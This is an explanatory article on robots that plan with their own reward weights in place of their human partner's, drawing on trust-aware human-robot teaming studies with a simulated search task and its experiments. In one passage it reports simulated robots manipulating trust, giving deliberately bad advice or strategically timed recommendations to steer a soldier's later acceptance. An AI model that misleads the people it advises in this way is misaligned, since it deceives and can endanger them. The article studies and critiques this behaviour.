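# When a robot assumes that its human partner shares its reward function

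## What does it mean for a robot to use its own reward in place of the human's?

Robots that plan their own actions often use a reward function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. The planning software picks the available action with the highest expected score. When the robot works with a person, the person's choices also affect the outcome, so the software needs a description of what that person is trying to achieve. The easiest description to write is a copy of the robot's own reward function. A robot that plans with this copy makes the own-reward assumption, which means it acts as if the human scored outcomes exactly as it does.

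Take a rehabilitation robot that sets exercises for an injured patient, an example from the University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*. Harder exercise brings a quicker recovery and more pain. Some patients will put up with the pain to be done sooner, and others would rather recover slowly and hurt less. A reward function expresses such a preference through reward weights, numbers that say how much each goal counts. With two goals it can be very short:

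reward = −(pain weight × pain) − (time weight × weeks to recovery)

The two weights add up to 1, and the minus signs mean that pain and waiting both reduce the reward. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) uses a reward of this form for a simulated search task, with penalties for lost health and lost time.

As an invented example, suppose a hard programme causes 6 units of pain and takes 4 weeks, while a gentle one causes 2 units and takes 10 weeks. A robot with a pain weight of 0.3 scores the hard programme at −4.6 and the gentle one at −7.6, so it recommends the hard one. A patient with a pain weight of 0.8 scores them at −5.6 and −3.6 and prefers the gentle one. The preference flips at a pain weight of 0.6. A patient with a pain weight of 0.5 also disagrees with the robot about how much pain matters but would still choose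 the hard programme, so this choice wouldn't reveal the robot's mistake about that patient.

The robot's 0.3 normally comes from its designer. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this "designer-set" reward function with the "personal" one that each human brings to the task. In their own experiments, Bhat and Shi write, "there is no true reward function". They gave participants a broad idea of the team's objectives and let them decide how to balance those objectives. Much earlier research instead assumed that a human supervisor held the correct reward function and that the robot had to recover it. Bhat and colleagues add that a person's own values may not be the best ones for the task. A patient who gives up on exercise after one bad morning is a plausible example. The own-reward assumption can therefore be wrong as a description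 of the person even when the designer's weights are defensible.

### Three uses of the human's reward

A planner can use the human's reward function to predict what the human will do, to judge whether the robot's help succeeded from the human's point of view, and to choose the robot's goal. A robot that assumes the human shares its reward function uses its own reward weights for all three, which leads to a different kind of error in each.

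Prediction is the most familiar use. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) argue that the most important purpose of modelling another agent is to inform one's own decisions. The planner forecasts the other agent's actions and then chooses its own best actions given that forecast. In Bhat and Shi's model, the human follows the robot's recommendation with a probability equal to their current trust in the robot. Otherwise the human chooses alone, by a bounded rationality model in which people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of the product of its expected reward and a coefficient for how consistently the person picks the better option. With that coefficient at 1, the robot in the example would expect a patient choosing alone to pick the hard programme about 95% of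 the time. For the patient with a pain weight of 0.8, the same formula with the patient's actual weights gives about 12%.

The choice of weights also affects whether a recommendation counts as a success, though this is less obvious. Bhat and Shi count a recommendation as a success if the recommended action brought the human at least as much reward as the alternative would have. The robot's estimate of the human's trust rises after a success and falls after a failure. Suppose the patient follows the advice, finishes in 4 weeks and has a miserable time. This is a success under the robot's weights, so its estimate of the patient's trust goes up. But if the patient's own weights make it a failure, as they do here, the patient's actual trust has gone down, assuming the model of trust is right.

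Prediction and the success test have right answers, at least in principle, but choosing the robot's aim means deciding whose preferences should count. Somebody has to decide whether the plan should maximise the designer's score or the patient's, and even a perfect estimate of the patient's weights would not settle this.

Bhat and Shi build three robot strategies out of these uses. The strategies differ in where they replace the robot's own weights with weights learned from the person's choices by a method called inverse reinforcement learning.

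| Strategy | Predicting the human | Judging success for the human | Choosing the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-learner | robot's own weights | robot's own weights | robot's own weights |
| Non-adaptive learner | learned weights | learned weights | robot's own weights |
| Adaptive learner | learned weights | learned weights | learned weights |

The non-learner makes the own-reward assumption throughout and never revises it. In Bhat and Shi's model this has an odd consequence. If the weights cannot change, a refusal that really comes from different priorities can only register as low trust or as a random slip. The non-adaptive learner drops the assumption but keeps its designer's goals: the rehabilitation robot would foresee that the patient is likely to turn down the hard programme, and would go on planning for a fast recovery. The adaptive learner takes over the learned weights as its own.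 Robot and human then do have the same reward function, or nearly so, because the robot's weights have moved to match the person's. (A further design, the assistance game, has the robot serve the human's reward function from the start, though only the human knows what it is.)

### Two neighbouring errors

Reward misspecification is any difference between the reward function a machine uses and the one it should use. The best-known kind involves no partner. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) repeats a standard example in which a designer rewards a robot for cleaning a room but leaves out that it should not vacuum the cat. That designer would reject the reward function on seeing the result. The designer of the rehabilitation robot, by contrast, might compare its pain weight of 0.3 with medical advice and stand by it. The misspecification in this case is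 that the robot attributes 0.3 to a patient whose weight is 0.8, and checking the robot's own goals, however carefully, would not have revealed this.

A robot can also know exactly what its partner wants but misjudge what the partner can do. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. Both know the goal and the reward function, but the partner's abilities are hidden from the robot. A list of ones and zeros records which abilities the partner has, and an action that needs a missing ability leaves the world unchanged. Their example is a person who leaves a household robot to carry a bulky object. The person may be doing this as part of a plan or because they can't lift the object.

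A patient who skips the hard exercise presents the same puzzle, because they may be avoiding pain or may be unable to move their shoulder that far. A robot with the wrong weights needs a better idea of what the patient would choose, while a robot that has misjudged the patient's abilities needs to stop assigning exercises the patient cannot do. A robot can also make both mistakes at once. Tisnikar and colleagues point out that one of the simplest ways to predict a partner is to run the robot's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) from the partner's position, which assumes that the partner has the same capabilities and does the task the same way.

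### Why designers make the assumption

Much of the theory of teamwork between machines assumes that all agents share one reward. In the standard model, each agent acts on what it can observe locally, and the reward depends on the state of the world and on all the agents' actions together. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places this model within a wider class of games, as the special case where all agents have the same reward. More recent work such as *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still begins from a shared team reward. A shared reward is convenient because any two joint plans can be ranked by a single score. If there are two reward functions, a plan may be better for one member and worse for the other, so the designer has to specify how to weigh them before the planner can start.

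Research on ad hoc teamwork builds agents to cooperate with strangers. The definition in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) assumes a common objective but lets teammates have individual rewards too, as long as these do not conflict with the common task. But the "vast majority" of existing work gives the agent and all its teammates a single reward function, according to Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026). Their own experiments include agents that all gather fruit, where one may want apples and another oranges. Bhat and colleagues similarly report that most research on robots that take human trust into account assumes a reward function that the whole team knows and shares.

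Taylor-Davies and colleagues accept that the assumption is accurate for some real tasks. Two warehouse robots from one manufacturer may well have the same reward function, because the same engineers wrote it into both. That reason doesn't apply to a human teammate, whose reward weights no engineer set.

### The false consensus effect in people

People do something similar with each other. In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) named the tendency to see one's own choices as relatively common and the alternatives as uncommon or odd. In one of their four studies, they asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Sixty per cent agreed. On average, those who agreed guessed that 62.2% of students would do so, while those who refused guessed 33.0%. The effect is the gap between the two groups'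 estimates, so people can show it without believing that they are in the majority. A tightrope walker, for example, can show it while knowing that few others walk tightropes.

Ross and colleagues treated this as a bias. The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that much of it is sound statistics, an argument that Krueger and Clement (1994) set out in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*. A person's own choice is a sample of one from the population, which is still evidence. Suppose that, before choosing, a student considers every possible share of willing sign-wearers, from none to all, equally likely. The student's best estimate is then one half. Agreeing to wear the sign should raise that estimate to two thirds, and refusing should lower it to one third. The students' actual guesses of 62.2% and 33.0% are close to those values.

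That defence depends on the guesser knowing little, but people keep projecting when they know more. Krueger and Clement asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality inventory, then had them estimate how many other people would agree. For every statement, those who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed. Explaining the bias beforehand, showing the true percentage after each guess, or doing both made no significant difference. The part of the bias that sound statistical reasoning could not justify was modest (a correlation of 0.16 between endorsing a statement and overestimating its popularity), but in a further experiment it persisted even when participants saw the unanimous responses of 20 randomly chosen others.

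Projection can still help on balance. In *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) had 31 hungry participants learn which of two snacks another person had chosen, for 20 pairs of snacks shown 30 times each, with feedback that was right 80% of the time. Participants made more errors when the other person's taste differed from their own, even in the last ten rounds, after learning had levelled off. Yet simulated players biased towards their own preferences did better on average than unbiased ones. One likely reason is that tastes overlapped. About 70% of participants preferred the same snack in a typical pair, so a person's own preference was a decent first guess about a stranger's.

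Bussmann and colleagues built an agent that deliberately uses its own values to estimate what is good for another agent. In a small grid world, a simulated robot shares a room with a cat, and each can injure the other. The software simulates the two changing places, scores the swapped situation with the values the robot has learned for itself, and includes that score in the robot's decisions. When the score had more weight, the robot harmed the cat less often but learned more slowly to keep itself safe. The method works because injury is bad for both of them. The researchers propose it as a starting guess for when a robot first meets a new kind of agent, and they warn that many rewards are specific to one agent or one task.

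The trade between pain and weeks of recovery looks like one of those. Dawes's argument does not help much here either, because a student guessing about students is a member of the group, while the rehabilitation robot is not a patient. The weight it gives to pain is evidence about patients only to the extent that the designer derived that weight from patients.

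## How does the assumption lead to poor coordination?

Bhat and colleagues built a search task simple enough to show how the own-reward assumption affects each step of a robot's planning. A soldier searches a series of buildings in a town where gunmen may be hiding. Before each search, a drone scans the building and reports the chance of a threat inside. A recommender robot then advises the soldier either to use an armoured robot for protection or to go in without it. The armoured robot prevents any injury but is slow to deploy. The soldier makes the decision, so the recommender can affect the mission only through its advice.

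The team's aims are to finish quickly and to keep the soldier unharmed, and using the armour helps one at the expense of the other. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, used an earlier version of the task, in which the soldier could put on heavy protective gear and one reward function covered the whole team. Bhat and colleagues instead gave the human and the robot a reward function each, of the same form:

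reward = −w × (health cost) − (1 − w) × (time cost)

Here w is the weight on health, between 0 and 1. In the simulation, going in without armour has a health cost of 10 if a threat is present. Using armour has a time cost of 10 whether or not there is a threat. All other costs are zero. The human and the robot agree on these costs and can differ only in w.

Let p be the probability of a threat at a site. Using armour always gives a reward of −10(1 − w), while going without gives an expected reward of −10wp, so armour is worth using when p is greater than (1 − w)/w. A human with w = 0.8 wants armour whenever p exceeds 0.25. For a robot with w = 0.4, the threshold is 1.5. Because p cannot exceed 1, this robot never recommends armour, even when there is certainly a gunman in the building.

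### How the robot models trust and acceptance

The robot also needs to predict whether the soldier will take its advice. To do so, it uses the trust model from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020). Trust, t, is a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a probability curve shaped by two positive numbers, α and β. They are running totals of good and bad experience with the robot, and mean trust is α/(α + β). Each robot success adds a fixed step to α, and each failure adds a fixed step to β. The starting totals and step sizes vary from person to person. As the totals grow, each new event changes trust less, so trust stabilizes. Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had worked with simulated drones, and its predictions had a typical error of 0.072.

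In the earlier version with protective gear, recommending gear counted as a success if a threat was present and a failure if not, regardless of anyone's reward weights. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) replaced this test with a comparison of the two actions' rewards, which can handle trade-offs between goals. In that study, 45 participants each searched 100 houses and reported their trust after every one. Trust tended to rise after successes and fall after failures, and the typical prediction error was 0.127.

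The last part of the model turns trust into behaviour. The probability that the human accepts a recommendation is

t + (1 − t)q

where t is the current level of trust and q is the probability that the human would have picked the recommended action without any advice. The second term covers the times when the human ignores the robot and happens to choose the same thing. Guo and colleagues call this behaviour "disuse", as opposed to reverse psychology, where a distrustful person does the opposite of what the robot recommends. The value of q comes from the bounded rationality model, with κ as its consistency or "rationality" coefficient. At κ = 0 the person chooses at random, and the simulated humans have κ = 1.

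The robot plans backwards from the last site, where it gives the advice with the highest immediate expected reward. At each earlier site, it adds the discounted value of the level of trust that the advice is likely to produce, because a trusting soldier is more likely to take later advice. The non-learner uses its own reward weights at every step of this calculation.

### Forty sites with two sets of weights

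Suppose the robot with w = 0.4 advises the human with w = 0.8 on a mission of 40 sites, 23 of which hold threats. Bhat and colleagues later used these numbers of sites and threats with human participants. The robot advises going in without armour every time. At a site with a threat, the robot's weights give an injury a penalty of 4 and the delay a penalty of 6, so going in without armour counts as the right choice even though the human gets hurt. The robot scores all 40 pieces of advice as successes. Under the human's weights, the penalty is 8 for the injury and 2 for the delay, so the advice fails at all 23 sites with threats and succeeds at the other 17.

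Suppose trust starts at Beta(5, 5), with a mean of 0.5, and each success adds 1 to the first parameter while each failure adds 1 to the second. The distribution ends as Beta(45, 5), with a mean of 0.90, under the robot's scoring and as Beta(22, 28), with a mean of 0.44, under the human's. The equal steps are a simplification, since Guo and Yang found that failures affect most people's trust more than successes do. If each failure counted double, the human's trust would end at about 0.30, while the robot's estimate would stay at 0.90 because the robot recorded no failures. In the actual studies, the robot also received the human's report of trust after each site, so its estimate would not have drifted this far.

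The wrong weights lead to wrong predictions from the start. Suppose the drone reports a 90% chance of a threat at the first site. The robot's weights imply that a soldier choosing alone would go in without armour about 92% of the time, so with trust at 0.5 the robot predicts a 96% chance that the soldier will accept its advice to do so. With the human's actual weights, a soldier choosing alone would go in without armour less than 1% of the time, and the chance of acceptance is about 50%. After 40 sites, the error in the trust estimate has widened the gap. Without the trust reports, the robot would now predict a 99% chance of acceptance at such a site, when the true figure would be 44%. The robot would therefore plan as if the soldier will nearly always go in without armour, when the soldier would actually send for it more than half the time.

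Correcting the robot's predictions about its partner could change its advice even if it kept its own goal. For this reason, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, expected the non-learner and the non-adaptive learner to make somewhat different recommendations. A robot that knew the soldier's reward weight would predict a loss of trust each time it advised against armour at a dangerous site. It might then recommend armour at a few early sites, against its own reward function, so that the soldier would be more willing to skip the armour later.

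That would be a mild form of manipulation. Guo and colleagues had found a stronger form in simulation: when the robot assumed that a distrustful human would do the opposite of what it advised, it sometimes gave deliberately bad advice and let trust fall further. The 2023 paper argues that the disuse rule eliminates trust manipulation as long as the human and robot have aligned values. In the example, their values are not aligned, so better predictions alone would not guarantee honest advice.

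### When disagreement looks like distrust or noise

A refusal could alert the robot to its mistake, but the non-learner has few ways to interpret one. Under the acceptance rule, the probability of a refusal is (1 − t)(1 − q). In the example, with trust at 0.5 and a 90% chance of a threat, the human refuses the robot's advice about half the time. With κ at 1, the robot's model predicts refusals at most about 8% of the time, even with zero trust, because hardly anyone would choose armour under the robot's weights.

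If the robot could also adjust κ, it could match the refusals by setting both trust and κ to about zero, which would describe a soldier who has no trust in the robot and chooses at random. But such a soldier would refuse half the advice at safe sites too. The actual soldier refuses only about 12% of the time when the drone reports a 10% chance of a threat, and refuses mostly at dangerous sites because the soldier cares about being hurt.

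A milder disagreement is easier to mistake for distrust and carelessness. A human with w = 0.55 wants armour only when the threat probability is above 0.82. With trust at 0.5, this person refuses about 31% of the time at a site with a 90% chance of a threat. The non-learner's model predicts the same rate for a person who shares the robot's weights but has a trust of 0.2 and a κ of 0.2. The refusal rate at those sites alone therefore can't distinguish a fairly trusting person with slightly different priorities from a distrustful and careless one.

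Robots that infer trust from behaviour are the most prone to this confusion. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues built a robot that clears a table with a person, who can step in and take an object before the robot does. The robot estimates trust from these interventions, assuming that they both measure task performance the same way. Clearing a wine glass earns 3 points, breaking it loses 9, and an intervention scores zero. Letting the robot take the glass therefore has a higher expected score than intervening if the robot's chance of success is above 75%, so an intervention suggests that the person thinks the chance is lower.

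The participants who supplied the data for this robot's model knew the point values in advance, so the assumption was reasonable in the experiment, but it might not be at home. Suppose the glass was a wedding present and breaking it would be as bad for its owner as losing 57 points. The owner should then step in unless the robot's chance of success is above 95%. An owner who thinks the robot succeeds 90% of the time would take the glass away, and the robot would interpret this as low trust in its abilities. Chen and colleagues' robot responds to low trust by moving plastic bottles first to show that it is capable. This might eventually persuade the owner, but the robot would never learn how much the glass matters to them.

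Direct reports of trust only partly solve the problem for the search robot. In Bhat and colleagues' studies, the robot uses these reports to estimate each person's starting totals and step sizes. In the 40-site example, the soldier's reported trust would fall while the robot recorded only successes. The Beta model cannot fit that decline, since successes can only raise mean trust. Its closest fit is a person who distrusted the robot from the start and whose trust hardly rises when it succeeds. The robot would then have a better estimate of how much the soldier trusts it, but it would be wrong about why.

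The 2022 experiment did find people who fit this description, whom Bhat and colleagues called disbelievers. Their trust was predictable and generally low. As a group, they were less extroverted and less agreeable than other participants and expected less of automation. Because the experiment scored everyone's advice with one reward function, a participant with different priorities could also have ended up in this group. The personality differences make it unlikely that different priorities explain the whole group.

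*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) makes better use of the rationality coefficient, treating a low value as a sign that the robot's model explains the person badly. The paper studies a small drone that flies around a walking person and predicts the person's path from an assumed destination. If the person steps around a coffee spill that the model does not include, the detour looks irrational, so the drone spreads its predictions over more possible paths and plans its flight more cautiously. In the search task, this method would stop the robot from making confident wrong predictions, but the robot's model still would not include the soldier's wish to avoid injury.

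The method works best when none of the objectives the robot considers explains the person's behaviour well. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied it to a robot arm whose user pushes it down to keep a cup close to the table, when the arm's model contains no preference about distance from the table. They acknowledge that if some objective in the model fits the push fairly well, the robot may mistake a preference missing from its model for slight noise in the person's behaviour. The human with w = 0.55 is a similar case, and the non-learner is at a greater disadvantage than the arm because it considers only one set of weights.

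### Advice that serves the wrong goal

Even with perfect predictions, a robot that maximises its own reward would aim for an outcome that the human does not want. The totals for the 40-site mission show how far that outcome is from the one the human wants. Each row assumes that the soldier always follows the policy named on the left, and the second row also assumes that the drone's scan identifies every threat correctly.

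| What the soldier does | Total by the robot's weights (w = 0.4) | Total by the human's weights (w = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Never uses armour, as the robot advises | −92 | −184 |
| Uses armour only at the 23 sites with threats | −138 | −46 |
| Uses armour at all 40 sites | −240 | −80 |

Of the three policies, following the robot's advice scores best under the robot's weights and worst under the human's. By the human's scoring, a soldier who ignored the robot and the drone and used armour everywhere would lose less than half as much as one who always followed the robot. Low trust therefore helps the soldier, because each refusal at a dangerous site avoids a loss. If the robot won back the soldier's trust without changing its advice, the soldier would be worse off.

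### What happened in simulation

Bhat and colleagues ran this model with many combinations of weights to see how much trust a simulated human would have at the end of a mission. They gave every site the same probability of a threat and drew each site's threat at random. The drone's readings clustered around 0.1 at safe sites and 0.9 at dangerous ones. To make the simulated humans realistic, the researchers took starting levels of trust and step sizes from participants in the 2022 experiment. The simulated humans chose by the acceptance rule and judged each piece of advice by how it turned out.

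The researchers varied how much weight the human and the robot each gave to health and found four regions of final trust. Trust could become very low when a cautious human worked with a risk-taking robot, or a risk-taking human with a cautious robot. The gap in trust between matched and mismatched pairs was larger when the probability of a threat was 0.7 than when it was 0.3. In further runs, they kept the weights fixed and raised the threat level. Trust grew in pairs with roughly similar weights. In mismatched pairs, it stayed high while threats were rare and fell as threats became common.

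The penalties in the reward function explain most of this. With a weight on health below 0.5, armour is never worth the delay, even in hindsight. Above 0.5, armour is the right choice in hindsight exactly when a threat was present. A human and a robot whose weights fall on opposite sides of 0.5 therefore disagree about every site that had a threat and agree about the rest. In a 40-site mission with the same starting trust and unit steps as before, a threat level of 0.3 leads to about 12 failures, and the human's trust ends at 0.66. A threat level of 0.7 leads to about 28 failures, and trust ends at 0.34. If the scans are accurate, these figures are the same whether the human or the robot is the more cautious partner.

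Bhat and colleagues conclude that matching values matters for trust only when the risk is high. But high risk in their simulation means frequent threats, because the penalty for an injury was 10 throughout. The trust model also counts every failure equally, however bad the consequences. Under this model, a robot that gave good advice at 39 sites and got the soldier killed at the fortieth would lose little trust. The result is good evidence that rare disagreements do little damage to trust in the model, but it may not apply to tasks where accidents are rare and severe.

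The researchers also compared an adaptive robot, which began with all weights equally likely, to a robot with a fixed weight of 0.5. They chose 0.5 because it was the average of the adaptive robot's starting beliefs. With equal penalties for injury and delay, a weight of 0.5 puts the threshold for armour at 1, so the fixed robot always favoured going in without armour, even though 0.5 sounds neutral.

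Humans with a weight on health below 0.5 wanted this advice and trusted the two robots about equally. Above 0.5, the fixed robot's risky advice reduced trust, while trust in the adaptive robot stayed high. The researchers saw the same pattern when they varied the threat level for two humans. The one with a weight of 0.3 trusted both robots equally at every level, but the one with a weight of 0.7 lost trust in the fixed robot as threats became more common and trusted the adaptive one much more. A robot therefore gains more by adapting when its fixed weight is a worse match for the person, and a designer who knew that most people put health first would not have chosen a fixed weight of 0.5.

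Trust was generally very low when human and robot were both extremely risk-averse, even though their weights matched. Bhat and colleagues attribute this to timing. The robot chooses its advice by expected reward, before anyone knows whether there is a threat, while the human judges the advice by the reward observed afterwards. If both have a weight on health of 0.95, armour is worth using at any threat probability above about 0.05, so the robot recommends it even when the drone reports 0.1. At nine out of ten such sites there is no threat, and the human counts the advice as a failure because the armour wasted time. If the robot recommended armour everywhere at a threat level of 0.3, about 28 of 40 recommendations would count as failures and trust would end at 0.34, the same as for the mismatched pair at a threat level of 0.7.

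This result depends on the human blaming the robot for a precaution that the human would also have favoured beforehand. Some people do judge advice by its outcome, and in the 2022 experiment reported trust often fell after advice that turned out badly. But someone that concerned about safety might still be glad of armour that proved unnecessary, just as few people resent their fire insurance in a year without a fire. Bhat and colleagues take the result as a reason not to fully match an extremely risk-averse human's weights, and suggest looking for a compromise between the human's weights and the robot's.

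## What happened when people worked with a robot that made this assumption?

Bhat, Shi and their colleagues turned the search task into a video game, and students at the University of Michigan played it with each of the three robot strategies. They report two experiments that differ mainly in the robot's starting estimate of what people want. In Experiment 1, with 30 people, the robot had an informed prior, a belief about human reward weights that the researchers built from the choices of earlier players. In Experiment 2, with 24 people, it had an uninformed prior, which treats every weight as equally likely. Adapting to the person raised trust considerably in Experiment 2 but barely changed it in Experiment 1.

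### Three missions, one with each robot

Each participant played three missions of 40 sites, with recommendations from a different strategy in each. They knew that they had to protect the soldier and finish quickly, but not which strategy was in use. At every site, the screen showed the drone's estimate of the threat, the average search time with and without the armoured robot, and the recommendation. After the search, participants moved a slider to report their trust in the advice while the mission clock was paused. The 2024 chapter by Bhat and colleagues reports that missions were limited to 25 minutes and that 23 of the 40 sites held a threat. It also reports that sending for the armoured robot took about 15 seconds and that meeting a threat without it reduced the soldier's health by 5 points.

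People differ a lot in how readily they trust a machine, so it helps to compare each person's results across strategies. But a bad experience in one mission can affect the next. To limit this, the researchers varied the order with a Latin square, in which each strategy comes first, second and third equally often. A single three-by-three square cannot also balance which strategy immediately follows which. In the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, for example, B immediately follows A twice, while C never does. Some carry-over may therefore remain in the results.

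After each mission, participants filled in a nine-question trust questionnaire, a scale of how far they intended to rely on the robot, and NASA's Task Load Index, which asks about effort, frustration and other kinds of workload. The researchers also counted how often each person chose the recommended action, and they scored the team's performance with this formula:

performance = w × (% of health left) + (1 − w) × (% of time left)

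Here w is the participant's own stated preference for health over time, which they gave on a slider before the mission. Someone with w = 0.7 who finished with 60% of the soldier's health and 30% of the time would score 51.

### Experiment 2: learning from scratch

| Average in Experiment 2 | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust over the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
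| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Trust questionnaire (0 to 100) | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| Agreements (out of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The adaptive learner did significantly better than both other robots on every measure of trust, on agreements and on intention to rely. Workload also differed significantly across the strategies and was lowest with the adaptive learner. When working with it, people reported less frustration and rated their own performance higher. Trust in the non-learner was lower after the last site than over the mission as a whole, so it fell as the mission went on, while trust in the adaptive learner held steady.

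The number of times people agreed with the adaptive learner also varied less from person to person, with a standard deviation of 2.9, compared with 5.5 for the non-learner. This is partly because nobody could agree more than 40 times, but we would also expect it if the non-learner's fixed weights suited some participants and not others.

The non-adaptive learner learns the person's weights but keeps its own goal, which makes it possible to separate the harm of mispredicting the person from the harm of pursuing the wrong reward. Its results are close to the non-learner's on every row of the table. Better predictions raised average trust by 0.03 and agreements by about 0.5, while changing the goal as well raised them by a further 0.20 and about 7. The harm in this experiment therefore came mainly from pursuing the wrong reward, and better predictions helped little while the robot kept its own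 goal.

Misprediction may still do harm in other tasks. In this one, the robot gives its advice before the human decides, so a wrong forecast does damage only if it changes the advice. Bhat and colleagues had expected better forecasts to change the advice somewhat, but people agreed with the two fixed-goal robots almost equally often, so any change was probably small. The robots also used people's trust reports to correct some of their errors. A robot that had to move at the same moment as its partner would depend much more on its forecast.

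### Why a weight of 0.5 went so badly

In an earlier report on 12 participants, Bhat and colleagues explain that they also used the uniform prior to set the weights of the two robots with fixed goals. The average of that prior is 0.5, and Experiment 2 probably used the same value. In the simulations, a robot with that weight always favoured going in without armour, because it treated an injury and a delay as equally bad.

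The performance formula puts injury and delay on a different scale. Fifteen seconds is 1% of a 25-minute mission, while an injury takes away 5% of the soldier's health, assuming full health is 100 points. A participant who put the slider in the middle would lose half a point of performance by using armour and 2.5 points by getting hurt, so they would score better with armour wherever the chance of a threat is above 20%.

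So if the experiment kept the simulation's costs, a participant and a robot could both have had a weight of 0.5 and still disagreed at most of the dangerous sites. The participant's weight would have been equivalent to about 0.83 on the simulation's scale. A soldier who never used armour would also have run out of health at the twentieth threat, with three still to come.

Some of the distrust in Experiment 2 may therefore reflect badly scaled costs more than a real difference in priorities. The effect on the person receiving the advice is the same, but a designer might have removed part of the problem without any learning by checking the units in advance. The adaptive learner could correct for both the scaling and a difference in priorities, since a higher learned weight on health makes up for an injury cost that is too low.

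### Trust rose, but performance barely moved

The average performance score was 5.7 points higher with the adaptive learner than with the non-learner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The University of Michigan nevertheless announced the study as the first to demonstrate that trust and team performance both improve when the robot adapts. Participants' ratings of their own performance did improve significantly.

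Bhat and colleagues suggest that the threat level and search times on the screen gave people enough information to decide for themselves. Participants made much the same choices whichever robot advised them. Only the adaptive learner came to recommend what they would have done anyway, and the researchers think this extra agreement raised trust and made the work feel easier. The game's design supports this explanation, because they had revised the screen before the 12-person study partly to help participants make their own decisions.

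This explanation is hard to reconcile with the team's own model of behaviour, however, in which trust is the chance that a person simply follows the advice. At the non-learner's average trust of 0.42, people would have followed about four in ten of its recommendations without weighing them up, including some bad ones at dangerous sites. If people really chose the same way with all three robots, the advice hardly influenced them, and the count of agreements mostly measures how well each robot matched decisions they had already made. The results would then show what people think of advice from a robot with other priorities, but much less about the damage such advice can do. Knowing how often people used the armour with each robot would help to decide between these accounts, but the researchers do not report it.

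The experiment may also have been too small to detect a real improvement in performance. The difference of 5.7 points is about a third of a standard deviation. Experiment 2 had 24 participants, but it would have needed about 75 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, assuming that one person's scores in different missions had a correlation of 0.5.

The score's weights are another weakness, because they come from the preferences participants stated before each mission. If a participant changed their mind between missions, their score would change even if everything in the game went exactly as before. The player in the example above, who finished with 60% of health and 30% of time, scores 51 with a stated weight of 0.7 on health and 48 with a weight of 0.6.

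### Experiment 1: starting with a good guess

Bhat and Shi built the informed prior from the choices of the 45 participants in the 2022 study. They ran their learning method on those choices, beginning with all weights equally likely, and averaged the results into one distribution for the general population. This distribution leaned towards saving health. The 30 participants in Experiment 1 then played the same three missions as the participants in Experiment 2.

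| Average in Experiment 1 | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust over the mission (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Trust questionnaire (0 to 100) | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| Agreements (out of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Workload | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
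| Performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |

Only the intention to rely on the robot differed significantly, and the adaptive learner scored lower on it than the non-learner. Bhat and Shi attribute the otherwise similar results to a good prior. The earlier players came from the same population and had used an earlier version of the same game, so their average weights already described the new participants well and left the adaptive learner little to correct.

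In both experiments, the non-learner assumed that the human shared its reward function. Average trust in it was 0.42 when its weights came from the uniform prior and 0.73 when they came from data, a larger gap than the one between the non-learner and the adaptive learner within Experiment 2. Agreements rose from 28.2 to 36.0. This comparison is less secure than one within a single experiment because the two groups were different people who were not randomly assigned to the experiments. Still, both groups were students of similar age at one university, and the gap is large. These results suggest that the assumption does little harm when the robot's reward happens to be close to the human's.

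The adaptive learner's results depended much less on its initial prior. It reached 35.6 agreements from the uninformed prior and 36.0 from the informed one, and people's intention to rely on it was 3.58 in one experiment and 3.70 in the other. Learning therefore helps protect against a bad initial guess. These results give little reason to add learning if a designer can first collect data from 45 people much like the eventual users.

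Collecting such data does not guarantee a good prior. Bhat and Shi point out that their participants were fairly alike, and that an accurate prior would be harder to build for a more varied population. Even an accurate average can be a poor guess about individuals. If half of a robot's users had a weight of 0.2 on health and half had 0.8, the average of 0.5 would describe none of them. A weight learned in one task also may not carry over to another where the possible losses of health and time are very different. In the 2022 study, Bhat and colleagues told players that the armour took about 10 seconds to deploy, and part of the players' pay depended on the soldier's health and the time taken. The prior still worked in the later game, where the armour took half as long again to deploy.

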